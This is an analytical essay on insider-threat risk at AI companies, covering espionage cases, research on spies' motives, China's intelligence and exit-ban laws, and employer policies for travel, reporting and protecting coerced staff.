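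In November 2026, Jensen Huang, the co-founder of the chip company Nvidia, admitted to an affair with a woman also suspected of spying for China, and the scandal ended his time as chief executive. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) identifies her as Alice Huang, an executive at the company Megaspeed. According to press reports, unnamed US officials believe that China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) recruited her and that surveillance showed her passing information to Beijing. China denies any espionage. Nvidia's board opened an investigation but does not think the affair compromised company secrets or national security.

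The public case against Alice Huang rests on anonymous claims. Even if they are true, they would not show that Jensen Huang told her anything secret.

Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative whom Ma quotes, thinks executives should learn to recognise manipulation. The signs he lists include a relationship that moves unusually fast, persistent questions about sensitive business, requests to meet influential colleagues, and encouragement to keep secrets. Most of these can also occur in an ordinary romance between people in the same industry. O'Neill concedes that by the time a security officer raises concerns, the executive may be too attached to listen, so he wants other people to have a way to intervene.

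Investigating an executive is difficult when that person runs the company. If the insider threat programme answers to the head of the organisation, as in American government agencies, its staff would have to ask the chief executive for permission to start the investigation, so they also need a way to report to the board.

### Peter Williams and the people who volunteer

Some of the most damaging insiders act without being recruited. Peter Williams, an Australian, was the general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris that develops hacking tools for the US government and its allies. Uren (2025) reports in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* that he had earlier worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency. His career made him look highly trustworthy on paper.

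Over three years Williams stole eight components of these tools and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker that openly advertises that it supplies the Russian government. He signed contracts that promised payment for each sale and further payments for technical support. Prosecutors put the price at up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He spent the proceeds on property, holidays, watches and jewellery. He admitted that the thefts cost his employer $35 million.

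Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, cryptocurrency, a house and luxury goods. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on the broker, as CyberScoop reported.

The broker offered Williams a market, and he supplied it. The Justice Department's account does not describe anyone befriending him or testing him with harmless requests, so training staff to recognise a recruiter would not have stopped him. His spending might have attracted attention, although expensive watches are less surprising on a general manager than on a junior engineer.

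### What Herbig's data show

Among known American spies, more volunteered than were recruited. Herbig collected public information on 209 Americans who committed espionage or closely related offences between 1947 and 2015, and grouped them by when they began. Her categories for their main motives include "divided loyalties", which means putting another country or cause before the United States, and "ingratiation", the wish to please someone.

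| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Volunteered | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| Main motive: money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Main motive: divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Main motive: disgruntlement | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Main motive: ingratiation | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Main motive: coercion | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Known to have foreign relatives | 53% | 24% | 46% |
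| Known to have foreign business or professional connections | 18% | 19% | 58% |
| Known to have foreign cultural ties | 9% | 15% | 51% |

The true share of volunteers is probably lower than the table shows. Many volunteers telephoned or walked into a foreign embassy, and the FBI is known to watch the embassies that would most welcome them. Professional recruiters take more care, so their recruits are harder to catch. Friends or relatives, rather than foreign intelligence services, brought in 11 of the 27 people recruited since 1990.

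Money has become less dominant as a motive for spying. Spying has seldom paid well, although Williams was paid far more than most. Of the 50 people since 1990 whose payments Herbig could establish, 34 received nothing, often because investigators stopped them before they could deliver.

The sharp rise in foreign ties since 1990 is hard to interpret. Herbig's later cases include more people convicted of breaking export controls or acting as foreign agents, offences that usually involve foreign contacts. Almost half of the recent offenders with foreign business or professional connections were born in the United States. The study also has no figures for colleagues with similar ties who never spied, which are needed to estimate how much a tie raises the risk.

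Coercion was the main motive for only five of the 209, and all five began spying before 1980. This is weak evidence that states rarely force people to spy, because Herbig counted only American citizens. Her data would exclude Williams and Alfozan even if a court had convicted both of espionage. Threats to relatives abroad probably affect foreign staff most, and AI companies employ many of them.

She also found that 43 per cent of the people who began spying since 1990 held no security clearance at the time. Some relied on accomplices or theft, while others passed on sensitive but unclassified information. Most secrets at an AI company are unclassified, so a programme that focused on cleared staff would miss most of the people who know them.

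### The critical path

Motives alone do not predict who will spy, since many people want money and very few sell secrets to get it. In *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, a 2015 article in a CIA journal, Shaw and Sellers reviewed past cases of espionage, leaks, sabotage and workplace violence to learn what sets those few apart. They found that four kinds of factor tended to accumulate in roughly the same order.

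The path begins with personal predispositions, such as drinking problems, a history of breaking rules, difficulty getting along with others, and contacts with hostile groups. In one study of 24 convicted American spies, 20 had difficulties with alcohol.

Financial, professional or personal stressors then put pressure on a vulnerable person. Thomas Dolce, a civilian employee of the US Army, did most of his spying during the three years when his wife was dying of cancer, not long after his mother's sudden death. In another study, 92 per cent of insiders had at least one bad experience at work, such as a poor appraisal, before they gave controlled or classified information to a foreign government.

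Concerning behaviour follows, such as lateness, quarrels, unreported foreign travel or breaches of security rules, and colleagues can often see it. A study of insiders who attacked computer systems found that 80 per cent had already come to their employers' attention for this kind of behaviour.

The last factor is a poor response by the organisation. Managers may ignore the behaviour, or they may react so harshly that they make things worse. One company dismissed its chief information officer for spying on executives' messages, and years later he hacked its systems. He said the security staff had humiliated him when they threw him out. Shaw and Sellers stress that a better response can stop someone from going on to harm the organisation.

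Practitioners have used the model widely since 2015, according to CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. It gives them a reason to consider an employee's troubles together, and to help the employee as well as suspect them. But the model is based on people who were caught, which limits what it can predict. Spies who drink heavily and quarrel with their managers are presumably easier to catch than sober, popular ones. If so, a study of caught spies will exaggerate how often spies behave badly, and a programme based on it will keep finding the same kind of spy.

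The figures also lack a comparison group. Interpreting the 92 per cent requires knowing how many loyal employees had a poor appraisal or a bad-tempered boss over the same period, and a large share of them surely did. Shaw and Sellers accept that only a small minority of people with the predispositions go on to do harm, and that very few employees show all four factors.

They also write that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts". This may hold for most saboteurs, but probably not for people who act under threat, such as the researcher whose father had a visit from a security officer. The foreign state would have created the stressor itself, and she might show no concerning behaviour until she copied a file.

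## Can a state legally oblige its nationals abroad to spy?

A government can pass a law requiring its citizens to help its intelligence services wherever they live, but it cannot send police into another country to enforce it. The best-known example is China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Its text does not clearly require Chinese employees abroad to spy on request, though Western politicians often cite it as proof that they must. Several lawyers and researchers who have studied the law think its wording hardly matters, because the Chinese state can punish people who refuse to help whether or not a statute requires them to.

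### What the Chinese laws require

The National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) was China's first public law on its intelligence work. Article 7 requires citizens and organisations to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law", as translated in Tanner's *Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law* (2017), and to keep secret any intelligence work they learn about. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to demand "needed support, assistance, and cooperation". An amended version of the law took effect on 27 April 2018, according to China Justice Observer's *National Intelligence Law of China (2018)* (2018).

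The law also contains safeguards. Article 8 requires intelligence work to follow the law, respect human rights and protect the legitimate interests of individuals and organisations. Article 19 forbids officers from abusing their powers or disclosing trade secrets, and Article 27 gives anyone the right to report officers who do. But the law has no procedure for suspending an improper demand, and Tanner, an American specialist on Chinese policing, suspects that a company could complain only to the agencies themselves. Cory (2026) told a US congressional commission that China has no independent judiciary able to review the state's access to data. Individuals and organisations therefore have no practical way to enforce Article 8.

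Article 28 sets the penalties for obstructing intelligence work. The agencies can recommend that the offender's employer take disciplinary action, or the police or state security can issue a warning or detain the offender for up to 15 days. If the obstruction amounts to a crime, the offender can be prosecuted. The law does not define obstruction or, as Tanner notes, distinguish it from failing to help.

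China's Counter-Espionage Law, passed in 2014 and revised in 2023, imposes similar duties. Article 8 of the revised law requires citizens and organisations to support counter-espionage work, and Article 32 forbids them to withhold evidence from state security officers investigating spying. A person who knows of someone else's spying and refuses to tell investigators about it can face up to ten days' detention. The revision also extended the law's protection beyond state secrets to any documents, data or materials related to national security, as America's National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) explained in a 2023 bulletin.

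These duties are mainly about catching people who spy on China. Tanner argues that the National Intelligence Law moved the obligation from "defense" to "offense" by requiring people to help China gather intelligence as well as protect its secrets.

### The argument that every national is a risk

The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion article, states the common view in a strong form: Article 7 made cooperation with the intelligence services "a requirement for all Chinese everywhere". A Canadian member of parliament took the same position in a debate recorded by openparliament.ca, saying that the law compels Chinese nationals "at home and abroad". Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

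1. The law binds Chinese citizens who live abroad.
2. The duty includes handing over an employer's secrets.
3. The Chinese state can enforce the duty against someone abroad.
4. A person who faces enforcement will comply.
5. Therefore every Chinese national with access to secrets is a risk.

The argument also depends on an intelligence officer finding the employee and making a request. Most people with a duty under Article 7 presumably never receive one.

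### Does the duty follow a citizen abroad?

On paper, Article 7 of China's intelligence law probably applies to citizens abroad, since its wording sets no limit on where they live. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a briefing from Sweden's national centre for knowledge on China, concludes that it does. The Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling also concluded in 2019 that the law applied to all Chinese citizens, but it worked from an English translation and principles of international law, and did not try to predict how a Chinese court would read the text.

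International law generally allows a state to make rules for its citizens abroad. In 1932, for example, the US Supreme Court upheld fines against Harry Blackmer, an American living in France who had ignored orders to come home and testify in a criminal trial. American officials could not arrest him in France, but they could seize his property in the United States.

Article 10, which some politicians rely on instead, allows intelligence agencies to work both at home and abroad, but it does not specify where citizens must help them. Pekingnology's *TikTok ban is no way to address concerns on China’s data security* reports that Representative Anna Eshoo, for example, said at a congressional hearing on TikTok that this article extends the law beyond China's borders.

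The Chinese telecommunications company Huawei commissioned a legal opinion from a Beijing law firm, Zhong Lun, that reached the opposite conclusion. Yang (2019), in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, quotes the opinion's claim that Huawei's employees outside China "are not subject to the territorial jurisdiction" of the law. That claim does not rule out a duty based on citizenship, which need not depend on territory.

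Beijing's position is ambiguous. In March 2019 Zhang Yesui, a vice-minister of foreign affairs, agreed that citizens and organisations must assist national intelligence work, but said that China asks its companies to "strictly abide by local laws" abroad. If the same applied to individuals, an engineer in California could refuse to steal trade secrets on the grounds that American law forbids it. But Zhang was talking about companies, and the Chinese law contains no such exception.

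The NCSC bulletin was more cautious than the politicians. It warned that Chinese laws might compel "locally-employed" Chinese nationals, meaning those who work for American firms in China.

It can also be unclear who counts as a citizen. Under Article 9 of China's Nationality Law, people who settle abroad and choose to take another nationality automatically lose their Chinese one, so a naturalised American should owe no duty under Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law. Carlsson warns that the Chinese authorities may not respect this. They claim that Gui Minhai, a Swedish citizen, has resumed his Chinese nationality, but Sweden does not accept this claim. She adds that Chinese leaders' statements treat people of Chinese ancestry as tied to China even if they hold no Chinese passport.

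### Does it include an employer's secrets?

The law's text gives some support to a narrow reading. Jeremy Daum, a legal scholar who writes for the website China Law Translate, argued in 2024 that it was "far from clear" that Article 7 was meant to make people actively gather or share information. He thinks Article 11 is the best guide to what the law means by intelligence work. It requires intelligence agencies to collect information about foreign-backed conduct that endangers China's security, so that the state can prevent or punish it. That description would cover a list of dissidents' foreign donors but not the design of an American company's AI chip.

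Gu Bin, of Beijing Foreign Studies University, defended China's National Intelligence Law in the Financial Times, writing that Article 7 "does not authorize pre-emptive spying" and that intelligence work must be defensive. The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China’s National Intelligence Law* (2019) replied that asking ordinary Chinese citizens to defend the country from unspecified threats has a bloody history.

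Article 12 may also support the narrow reading, because it lets the agencies establish "cooperative relations" with individuals and entrust work to them. This separate arrangement would be largely unnecessary if every citizen already had to spy on demand. Article 9 provides for rewards for major contributions, although a state can reward people for doing something it could compel.

Tanner finds the law much broader. It does not define "intelligence", and Article 2 ties intelligence work to Xi Jinping's "overall" concept of national security, which includes economics and technology. The interests the law protects include sustainable economic and social development. An official who wanted the design of a foreign AI supercomputer could easily argue that China's development depended on it.

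Chinese authorities have interpreted related terms broadly. Yang reports that China has used "national security" to justify investigating staff of non-governmental organisations and Chinese nationals who work for foreign media. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, published by the Canadian intelligence service, cites regulations under the Counter-Espionage Law that cover "fabricating or distorting facts".

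Neither side can cite a published ruling on whether the duty extends to a foreign employer's trade secrets. This uncertainty helps an official who demands them. An engineer could reply that Article 11 covers only threats to China, but she would have no independent court to confirm that reading.

### What can the state do to someone who refuses?

An employee abroad faces little punishment under the statute for refusing to spy. Even if refusing counted as obstruction, Chinese police could detain her for at most 15 days, and only if she travelled to China or another country handed her over. Stealing a trade secret carries up to ten years in prison in the United States, so if she considered only the written penalties, she would refuse.

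Daum points out that Article 7 has no enforcement mechanism of its own, but he thinks people would find it hard to resist a direct request from the security services. Paul Haswell, a lawyer in Hong Kong whom Yang interviewed, called the question of territory "a red herring". He said that anyone who refuses the state will face consequences, "be they legal or more sinister".

*Lawfare by proxy*, a commentary from Sinopsis, a Czech project that studies China, argues that the law "only codifies common practice". According to the commentary, Chinese citizens would have found it difficult to refuse the intelligence services even before Xi came to power, and refusal has since become almost impossible regardless of the law's wording. Carlsson agrees that the pressure comes from basic power relations and custom, and concludes that the law made no practical difference to Chinese citizens.

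Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, argues more generally in *Huawei*, a commentary on the company's legal defence, that the Chinese government can apply "a whole variety of pressures" to a company or individual besides criminal prosecution, because it recognises no limits on its power. The Government of Canada paper gives examples of punishment outside the ordinary legal process, including the seizure of Hong Kong booksellers and the denial of visas.

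These writers disagree about what Article 7 means, but they broadly agree that a person's safety depends little on its wording. Repealing it would not protect an employee if the police where her parents live took an interest in her. Sinopsis suggests that governments still cite the article so often because quoting a published law is easier than explaining the Chinese political system or revealing classified incidents.

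If the state's power to punish matters more than the statute, citizenship is a poor measure of who is vulnerable. Carlsson warns that people without Chinese citizenship can still come under pressure through family or property in China. A Chinese citizen who never intends to return and whose close relatives have all left China may have much less to fear. Exit bans, which stop a person from leaving the country, and threats to relatives can work on people of any nationality.

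### Will the employee comply?

A legal duty to spy does not guarantee compliance, and there are no reliable figures on how many people agree when an intelligence service asks. Even those who refuse may tell no one about the request, to protect their families.

Xu Yanjun's operation against GE Aviation offers a little evidence that a statute is awkward to use for secret recruitment abroad. The National Intelligence Law took effect on 28 June 2017, during the operation, yet in early 2018 Xu was still hiding his real employer from David Zheng. He could not have invoked a duty to the intelligence services without revealing that he worked for one, and Zheng might then have gone to the FBI. Once an employee knows who is asking, however, an officer could use the law as a threat, by telling her she has no choice, or as an excuse, by telling her she is only obeying it.

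The conclusion that every Chinese national is a risk also treats the possibility of spying as evidence of how likely it is. If, for illustration, intelligence officers approached one in 200 of the Chinese nationals at American AI companies, and one in five of those complied, then one in 1,000 would give away secrets. The true numbers could be higher or lower, and one theft could still be very damaging. But employers cannot estimate either number from Article 7 alone, and whether they should take nationality into account depends on more than this law.

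### Why companies are easier to compel

Much of the debate about Article 7 has concerned companies, which are more exposed than an individual living abroad. A Chinese company has its headquarters, managers, licences and bank accounts within the state's reach. Lawyers told Yang that such a company would find it especially hard to refuse to give the authorities data stored in China. One of them, Wang Congwei of the Beijing Jingshi law firm, said Huawei "cannot refuse".

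Foreign companies in China have also complied with government requests for information. In 2005 a Chinese court sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison after Yahoo provided information about his emails. Yang found no public example of a company that had resisted such a request, except by leaving the country.

In a statement reproduced by The Strategist, Huawei said that no government had ever asked it to do intelligence work. In its opinion for Huawei, Zhong Lun argued that no Chinese law empowers the authorities to demand a "backdoor", a hidden way into Huawei's equipment. Lester Ross, an American lawyer in Beijing, told Yang that this was "disingenuous" because it avoided the larger question of what cooperation Huawei owes the intelligence services.

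The opinion's independence is also doubtful. Sinopsis reports that one of its two authors belonged to the Communist Party. Chinese lawyers who openly challenge the party risk disbarment or prison. Huawei also cited a review by the London firm Clifford Chance, but the firm expressly declined to give a legal opinion on Chinese law.

Tanner and Carlsson interpret the drafting history differently. A draft from May 2017 named "enterprises" and several other kinds of body among those with a duty to help, whereas the final version refers simply to organisations. Tanner sees this as a concession to critics, though perhaps not a useful one, since officials could approach a company's staff as individual citizens. Carlsson thinks the drafters chose the broader word so that no organisation could claim an exemption. The final wording fits her interpretation better, because a company is plainly an organisation.

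Carlsson also distinguishes between foreign and Chinese corporate groups. If an American company has a branch in Shanghai, the law covers the branch but not the American parent. If a Chinese company has a subsidiary in Stockholm, the parent can instruct the subsidiary to cooperate, and can replace its managers with Chinese citizens who have a duty to cooperate.

The Chinese state has other ways to influence companies. *TikTok's Identity Crisis* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) describes how TikTok's sister companies are connected to the party-state through share ownership, a board seat and an internal party organisation. But according to Lawfare, the government does not always make companies hand over their data, and compliance with Chinese law is "a negotiation".

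An individual has much less room to negotiate with a state than a large company does. A company can employ lawyers, delay, offer part of what an official wants or threaten to move jobs elsewhere. If officials visit an engineer's family, she has none of these options unless her employer or the government of the country where she lives helps her. Even if she works for an American AI company that has no offices in China and can ignore an order from Beijing, she may not feel able to ignore a phone call from a Chinese official.

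### How other states compel assistance

Many democracies also require people or companies to help their intelligence services in secret. The table compares the Chinese law with Article 15 of Russia's 1995 law on its Federal Security Service (FSB), Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018, and the permanent wiretapping provisions of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA).

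| | Whom the state can order to help | Secrecy | Court review | Reach abroad | Penalty for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Any citizen or organisation | Duty to keep intelligence work secret | No independent review | No stated limit for citizens | Up to 15 days' detention for obstruction, or prosecution if it is a crime |
| Russia | State bodies, companies and other organisations | State secrecy rules | A court must authorise interception, but officers need not show providers the order | None stated in the article | Set by other laws |
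| Britain | Telecommunications operators | Unauthorised disclosure is a crime | A judicial commissioner reviews the decision to issue a warrant | Some powers cover operators abroad | Up to two years in prison for knowingly failing to assist with an interception warrant |
| Australia | Communications providers, and named individuals who can unlock a device | Up to five years in prison for disclosing a notice | No judge approves a notice to a provider first, but courts can review it | Foreign providers with users in Australia | Fines of about A$10 million for companies, and prison for individuals who defy an unlocking order |
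| United States | Carriers, landlords, custodians or others named in a court order | The helper must protect the secrecy of the surveillance | A judge of a special court approves the order first | Mainly surveillance inside the country | Contempt of court |

The British, Australian and American laws give officials specific powers, mostly over companies that carry or store communications. None of them obliges citizens in general to assist intelligence work, but an Australian order can require a named employee to help officers get into a particular computer. When the Australian law passed, technology companies worried that the government might secretly order their Australian staff to weaken products. The government replied that it would address such demands to the company.

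American companies can also challenge government demands for data in court. Microsoft won an appeal against a demand for data it stored in Dublin, as Yang recounts, but Congress then passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires companies under American jurisdiction to hand over data held overseas. Tanner mentions other lawsuits against secret American demands, and notes that Executive Order 12333, which governs US intelligence gathering, defines its terms and sets limits in a way the Chinese law does not.

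America's allies do not always find these safeguards sufficient. Section 702 of FISA also lets the government make communications providers help collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. This power is temporary, and Congress renewed it for two years in April 2024. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down an agreement on sending Europeans' personal data to the United States, partly because Europeans had no adequate legal remedy against American surveillance. *The National Security Internet* (Chander, 2026) describes a growing demand that technology suppliers be immune from foreign law. France's cybersecurity agency requires this of cloud providers serving government bodies, which excludes American companies.

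The United States applies similar reasoning to its adversaries. A 2021 rule lets the government restrict digital services from suppliers "subject to the jurisdiction" of a foreign adversary, even without proof that they have ever passed on data. Chander doubts that such barriers protect much, because a foreign state can still hack a domestic company or buy the data.

Article 15 of Russia's FSB law obliges organisations to help the FSB, but Article 19 lets it enlist individuals only with their consent. A Russian engineer abroad therefore has more legal freedom to refuse than a Chinese one. An employer would be unwise to assume that she is safer in practice, because an officer can obtain her consent by threatening her relatives in Russia.

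## How are employees pressured through family and travel, and what can an employer do?

A government that wants an employee's help can question her relatives, stop her or them from leaving the country, hold their passports, or detain her when she visits. Human rights groups have documented such pressure in China, mostly against dissidents, ethnic minorities and people the authorities want to bring home. There is much less public evidence that states use it to obtain technology. An employer can do little for a family in another country, but it decides how to treat an employee who reports a threat, and she will consider that before she reports one.

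### Pressure on relatives

China's government has increasingly punished the families of human rights advocates, according to the rights group Safeguard Defenders, as reported by The Independent. The group says the authorities place exit bans on political targets and their relatives, and use other methods to control those who get out. Safeguard Defenders' *Trapped* (2023) describes officials in some cases using the bans to hold people in China hostage until a relative overseas returns, a practice known as "persuade to return".

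Associations abroad sometimes pressure people to return to China. ICIJ's *China relied on extrajudicial means to force thousands of fugitives to repatriate* mentions that a local Chinese association pressed a resident of Spain, accused of a minor environmental offence, to go back. The practice is hard to measure because the Chinese government does not publicly identify its targets.

Officials in these cases wanted the victims to return home, and none is known to have had technical secrets. But officials can use the same tactic, such as visiting a fugitive's parents, to ask an engineer for files.

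Fear can put pressure on families without any explicit threat. Uyghurs abroad often stop contacting their relatives in Xinjiang, where the government monitors all electronic communication in and out, according to The China Project's *Xinjiang exit bans keep Uyghur ‘agitators’ in place, divide families* (2023). Many of the relatives delete overseas contacts from their phones. An employer would see no sign that an employee and their relatives had cut contact.

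### Exit bans and detention during visits

By 2023 China had 15 laws that allowed exit bans, five of them new or amended since 2018, according to *China steps up use of exit bans under Xi Jinping* (Hong Kong Free Press, 2023). The number of cases mentioning such bans in the Supreme Court's database rose eightfold between 2016 and 2020, though this could simply be because courts published more judgments. Safeguard Defenders estimates that at least tens of thousands of people are under exit bans at any one time, excluding bans based on ethnicity, which it puts in the millions. Many people learn of a ban only at the airport, often without being given a reason.

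Amnesty International's *EU action needed to end China’s exit bans targeting human rights defenders* (2026) shows how exit bans can affect whole families. Police detained Yu Wensheng, a human rights lawyer, and his wife Xu Yan on their way to meet EU diplomats, and both served prison sentences for "inciting subversion of state power". In June 2026, after their release, officials stopped the couple and their son from leaving China. That same month, the Chinese government published a plan promising to "prevent and rectify" unlawful travel restrictions on the relatives of people involved in crimes.

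The other case concerns Gao Zhen, an artist with permanent residence in the United States. Chinese authorities detained him in August 2024, apparently over works he had made years earlier, and then kept his wife from leaving China. Their seven-year-old son is a foreign national, but his mother could not travel, and he was still in Beijing with her in August 2026.

A regulation that took effect on 15 September 2026 extends exit bans in ways that matter more to engineers. If a Chinese citizen commits an offence abroad that endangers national security or interests, officials can stop her from leaving China for six months to three years after she next returns. The government of her home province can impose the ban once a Chinese diplomatic mission has verified the conduct (Mok, 2026, *State Council, Regulations for the Control of Entry and Exit*).

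The regulation also lets the commerce ministry and other central authorities bar a citizen from leaving the country if their breach of technology export rules may endanger industrial or technological security. Song and Guan (2026), who analysed the regulation for the law firm Han Kun, say this kind of ban has no fixed length. They add that officials may not restrict someone solely because of their occupation or employer, and must normally give written reasons. But officials need not give notice in national security or criminal investigation cases, which are the ones most likely to involve an AI engineer.

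Song and Guan advise Chinese companies to review cases in which staff leave to join overseas competitors, and warn that even a conversation might count as a transfer of controlled technology. An engineer who moved from a Chinese AI company to an American one could therefore visit her parents and find that officials regard her new job as an illegal export. The officials could bar her from leaving China, then offer to lift the ban in return for help. This is a possible use of the regulation, which is too new to have much of a record. China's internet regulator says the rules target people involved in illegal cross-border activities, not ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026).

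Officials may also be able to pressure people through their property and identity documents. Some people who have taken a foreign nationality still use their old Chinese identity documents, and Song and Guan expect the authorities to catch more of them by comparing databases. Such people may face penalties, or have trouble selling or inheriting a flat in China. An official could offer to overlook the problem, but there is less evidence of this than of exit bans.

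### How many technology thefts rest on coercion alone?

The number of employees pressured through family or travel is unknown. The public record of the Ding, Alfozan and Williams cases contains no allegation of coercion. Xu Yanjun had photographs of David Zheng's family, but by the appeal court's account he relied on invitations and payments. Coercion was also rare among the American spies in Herbig's study.

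There is reason to think coercion really is uncommon. A threat turns the employee against the intelligence officer, while a paid helper is more likely to return with more information. Officers can also use both methods, so a case that began with money may later involve a threat, and investigators would not record it as coercion alone.

On the other hand, a coerced employee may hide the threat even after her arrest if her relatives are still within reach of the people who made it. So the small number of known cases should not reassure an employer much. The treatment of dissidents' families shows that the Chinese state is able and willing to put pressure on people through their relatives, but not how often it would do so to get a chip design.

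### China's limits on its own researchers

Beijing has been restricting travel by its own AI specialists because it fears they will take technology to the United States. In early March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities were warning leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers against visiting the United States. Later that month it emerged that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns the AI company DeepSeek, had taken the passports of key research staff, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel*. It is unclear whether the company or the government ordered this. The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* could not establish how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees were affected.

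The state's role was clearer by May 2026, when government agencies were requiring people in advanced AI work at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before going abroad, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). China had long imposed such limits on academics, public employees and managers of state-owned companies, but Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, describes their extension to private AI companies as new. In April officials had also stopped the co-founders of Manus, an AI start-up, from leaving the country, and ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of the company. Unlike Yu and Gao, the Manus founders had technical knowledge, but the state was trying to keep that knowledge in China rather than make them steal anyone else's.

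The restrictions then spread to families. According to a Bloomberg report of 28 September, cited in *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need permission even for short trips abroad. This isn't a blanket ban, and it is unclear whether it covers the families of everyone under restriction. A researcher whose family is covered is less likely to accept a job while at a conference abroad, because the family may be unable to join him.

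The policy may have drawbacks for China. Damien Ma of the think tank Carnegie China told a newspaper that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent, as Nusca reports. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious specialists may have to choose early in their careers whether to stay or leave, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). It is too early to check these predictions, but they are relevant to any AI company tempted to forbid its staff to visit home. Such a rule would cut some employees off from their parents for as long as they kept the job, and a few would probably go anyway without telling the company.

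### Before and during a trip

The cheapest protection is a briefing before travel, in which someone from the security team tells the employee which subjects she must not discuss, how an approach might begin and whom to call if one does. Song and Guan give similar advice to Chinese companies that send engineers abroad. They recommend written records and clear limits on what each traveller may share, with stricter checks for core technical staff than for people on routine business.

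Officials may keep an exit ban secret until the employee reaches the airport, so a briefing can't rule one out. She and the company should therefore agree in advance on a plan that names a local lawyer and someone at the company who will notice if she misses her flight. They should also decide beforehand whether her salary will continue while she is stuck.

She should also travel with a clean device, a laptop or phone lent for the trip that holds only what the trip requires. The company wipes it when she returns, before it can connect to anything important. Xu's colleagues copied visitors' computers while the visitors were at dinner, and would have got very little from a clean device. This doesn't protect what a traveller remembers. The rule also has to cover personal devices, since Zheng had put GE's files on his own computer.

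Suspending her access during the trip deals with demands that she log in and fetch something. If her account does not work abroad, she can say so truthfully, and an officer gains nothing by insisting. Google had such limits for staff travelling to China. It is fairest to apply them automatically to everyone who visits a given country, executives included, so that no traveller feels singled out. An officer can still tell her to fetch the material when she gets home, so somebody should talk to her within a few days of her return, and ask how the trip went before asking whether anything odd happened.

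### After an approach or a threat

A threatened employee needs someone to tell, and her manager is usually a poor choice. He decides her pay, may gossip, and has probably never dealt with an intelligence service. The employer should instead give her a confidential way to reach two or three trained people at any hour, because calls from home often come at night. They should explain at the start what they may have to pass on and to whom, since a cleared contractor cannot keep a threat from the government. Confidentiality also protects her relatives, who may suffer if the foreign service learns that she reported the threat, so she should not discuss the report with them over a line that someone may be monitoring.

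A reporting channel is of little use unless the company also promises not to punish prompt reporting. The promise would need to cover anyone who reports an approach or a threat before handing over anything important, even if they should have mentioned the contact sooner. It should be in writing, because a frightened employee will look for the exceptions. A private employer should admit that it cannot bind prosecutors or guarantee a government clearance, but it can promise that the employee will keep their job.

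A thief who suspects he is about to be caught might exploit this promise by inventing a threat to explain what he copied. The company can keep investigating the copying while it looks into the threat, and it should not promise immunity for thefts an employee has already committed.

Legal and consular help for relatives often achieves less than families hope. If an engineer's brother is a citizen of the country where he lives, no foreign consul can demand to see him. China does not recognise dual nationality, so officials there may accept only the Chinese passport of a relative who has two. A relative who holds only a foreign nationality has a better claim to consular help, although the case of Gao Zhen's son shows the limits of that help.

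A company can still pay for a local lawyer to assess whether the officials acted within their powers, and it can help relatives who are free to leave get visas. Amnesty International urges European governments to offer threatened families emergency visas, temporary relocation and academic fellowships. Its recommendation is meant for human rights defenders, but a large AI company could pay for similar help.

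Moving the employee to less sensitive work removes the access the officer wants. She should keep her full pay, and at an AI company this has to include her shares, which may be worth more than her salary. Otherwise she loses money for being honest. The move should also have an end date or a review, or colleagues will come to see it as a permanent punishment.

### An engineer whose brother is questioned

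In a hypothetical case, an engineer trains models at an AI company in California on a work visa that depends on her job. Her brother runs a restaurant in the city where they grew up. One evening he calls to say that two men came in, asked where his sister works and what she does, and admired his liquor licence, but did not ask him for anything.

Suppose her company has a punitive policy. The handbook tells staff to report foreign contacts, but she remembers that a colleague who did so lost his access the same afternoon and left within two months. If she reports the visit, she may lose her job and then her visa, which would send her back to the city where the two men work. Reporting would not make her brother any safer. If she says nothing, the men may never return, so she decides to wait.

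Three weeks later one of the men writes to ask her for something small, a list of the people on her team. He adds that her employer would be unhappy to learn she had kept quiet about the visit to her brother. The company's own reporting rule is now part of the threat. She could still confess, but the consequences would be worse than on the first evening, and worse again once she has sent the list. The company knows none of this and may first notice her when she copies a file, by which time she will look like a willing spy.

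Under a supportive policy, she calls the reporting line the next morning. The security officer asks what the men said and who else knows, and tells her that he will inform the FBI. Within a week she is working on an already released product at the same pay. A lawyer confirms that the move does not affect her visa, and another advises her brother about his licence. When the man writes, she can truthfully answer that she no longer works on anything he would want.

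He may lose interest, or he may have the restaurant closed out of spite, and her employer cannot prevent that. The company has also lost a good engineer from an important project for some months, but it has learned that somebody is interested in the project and can warn the rest of the team.

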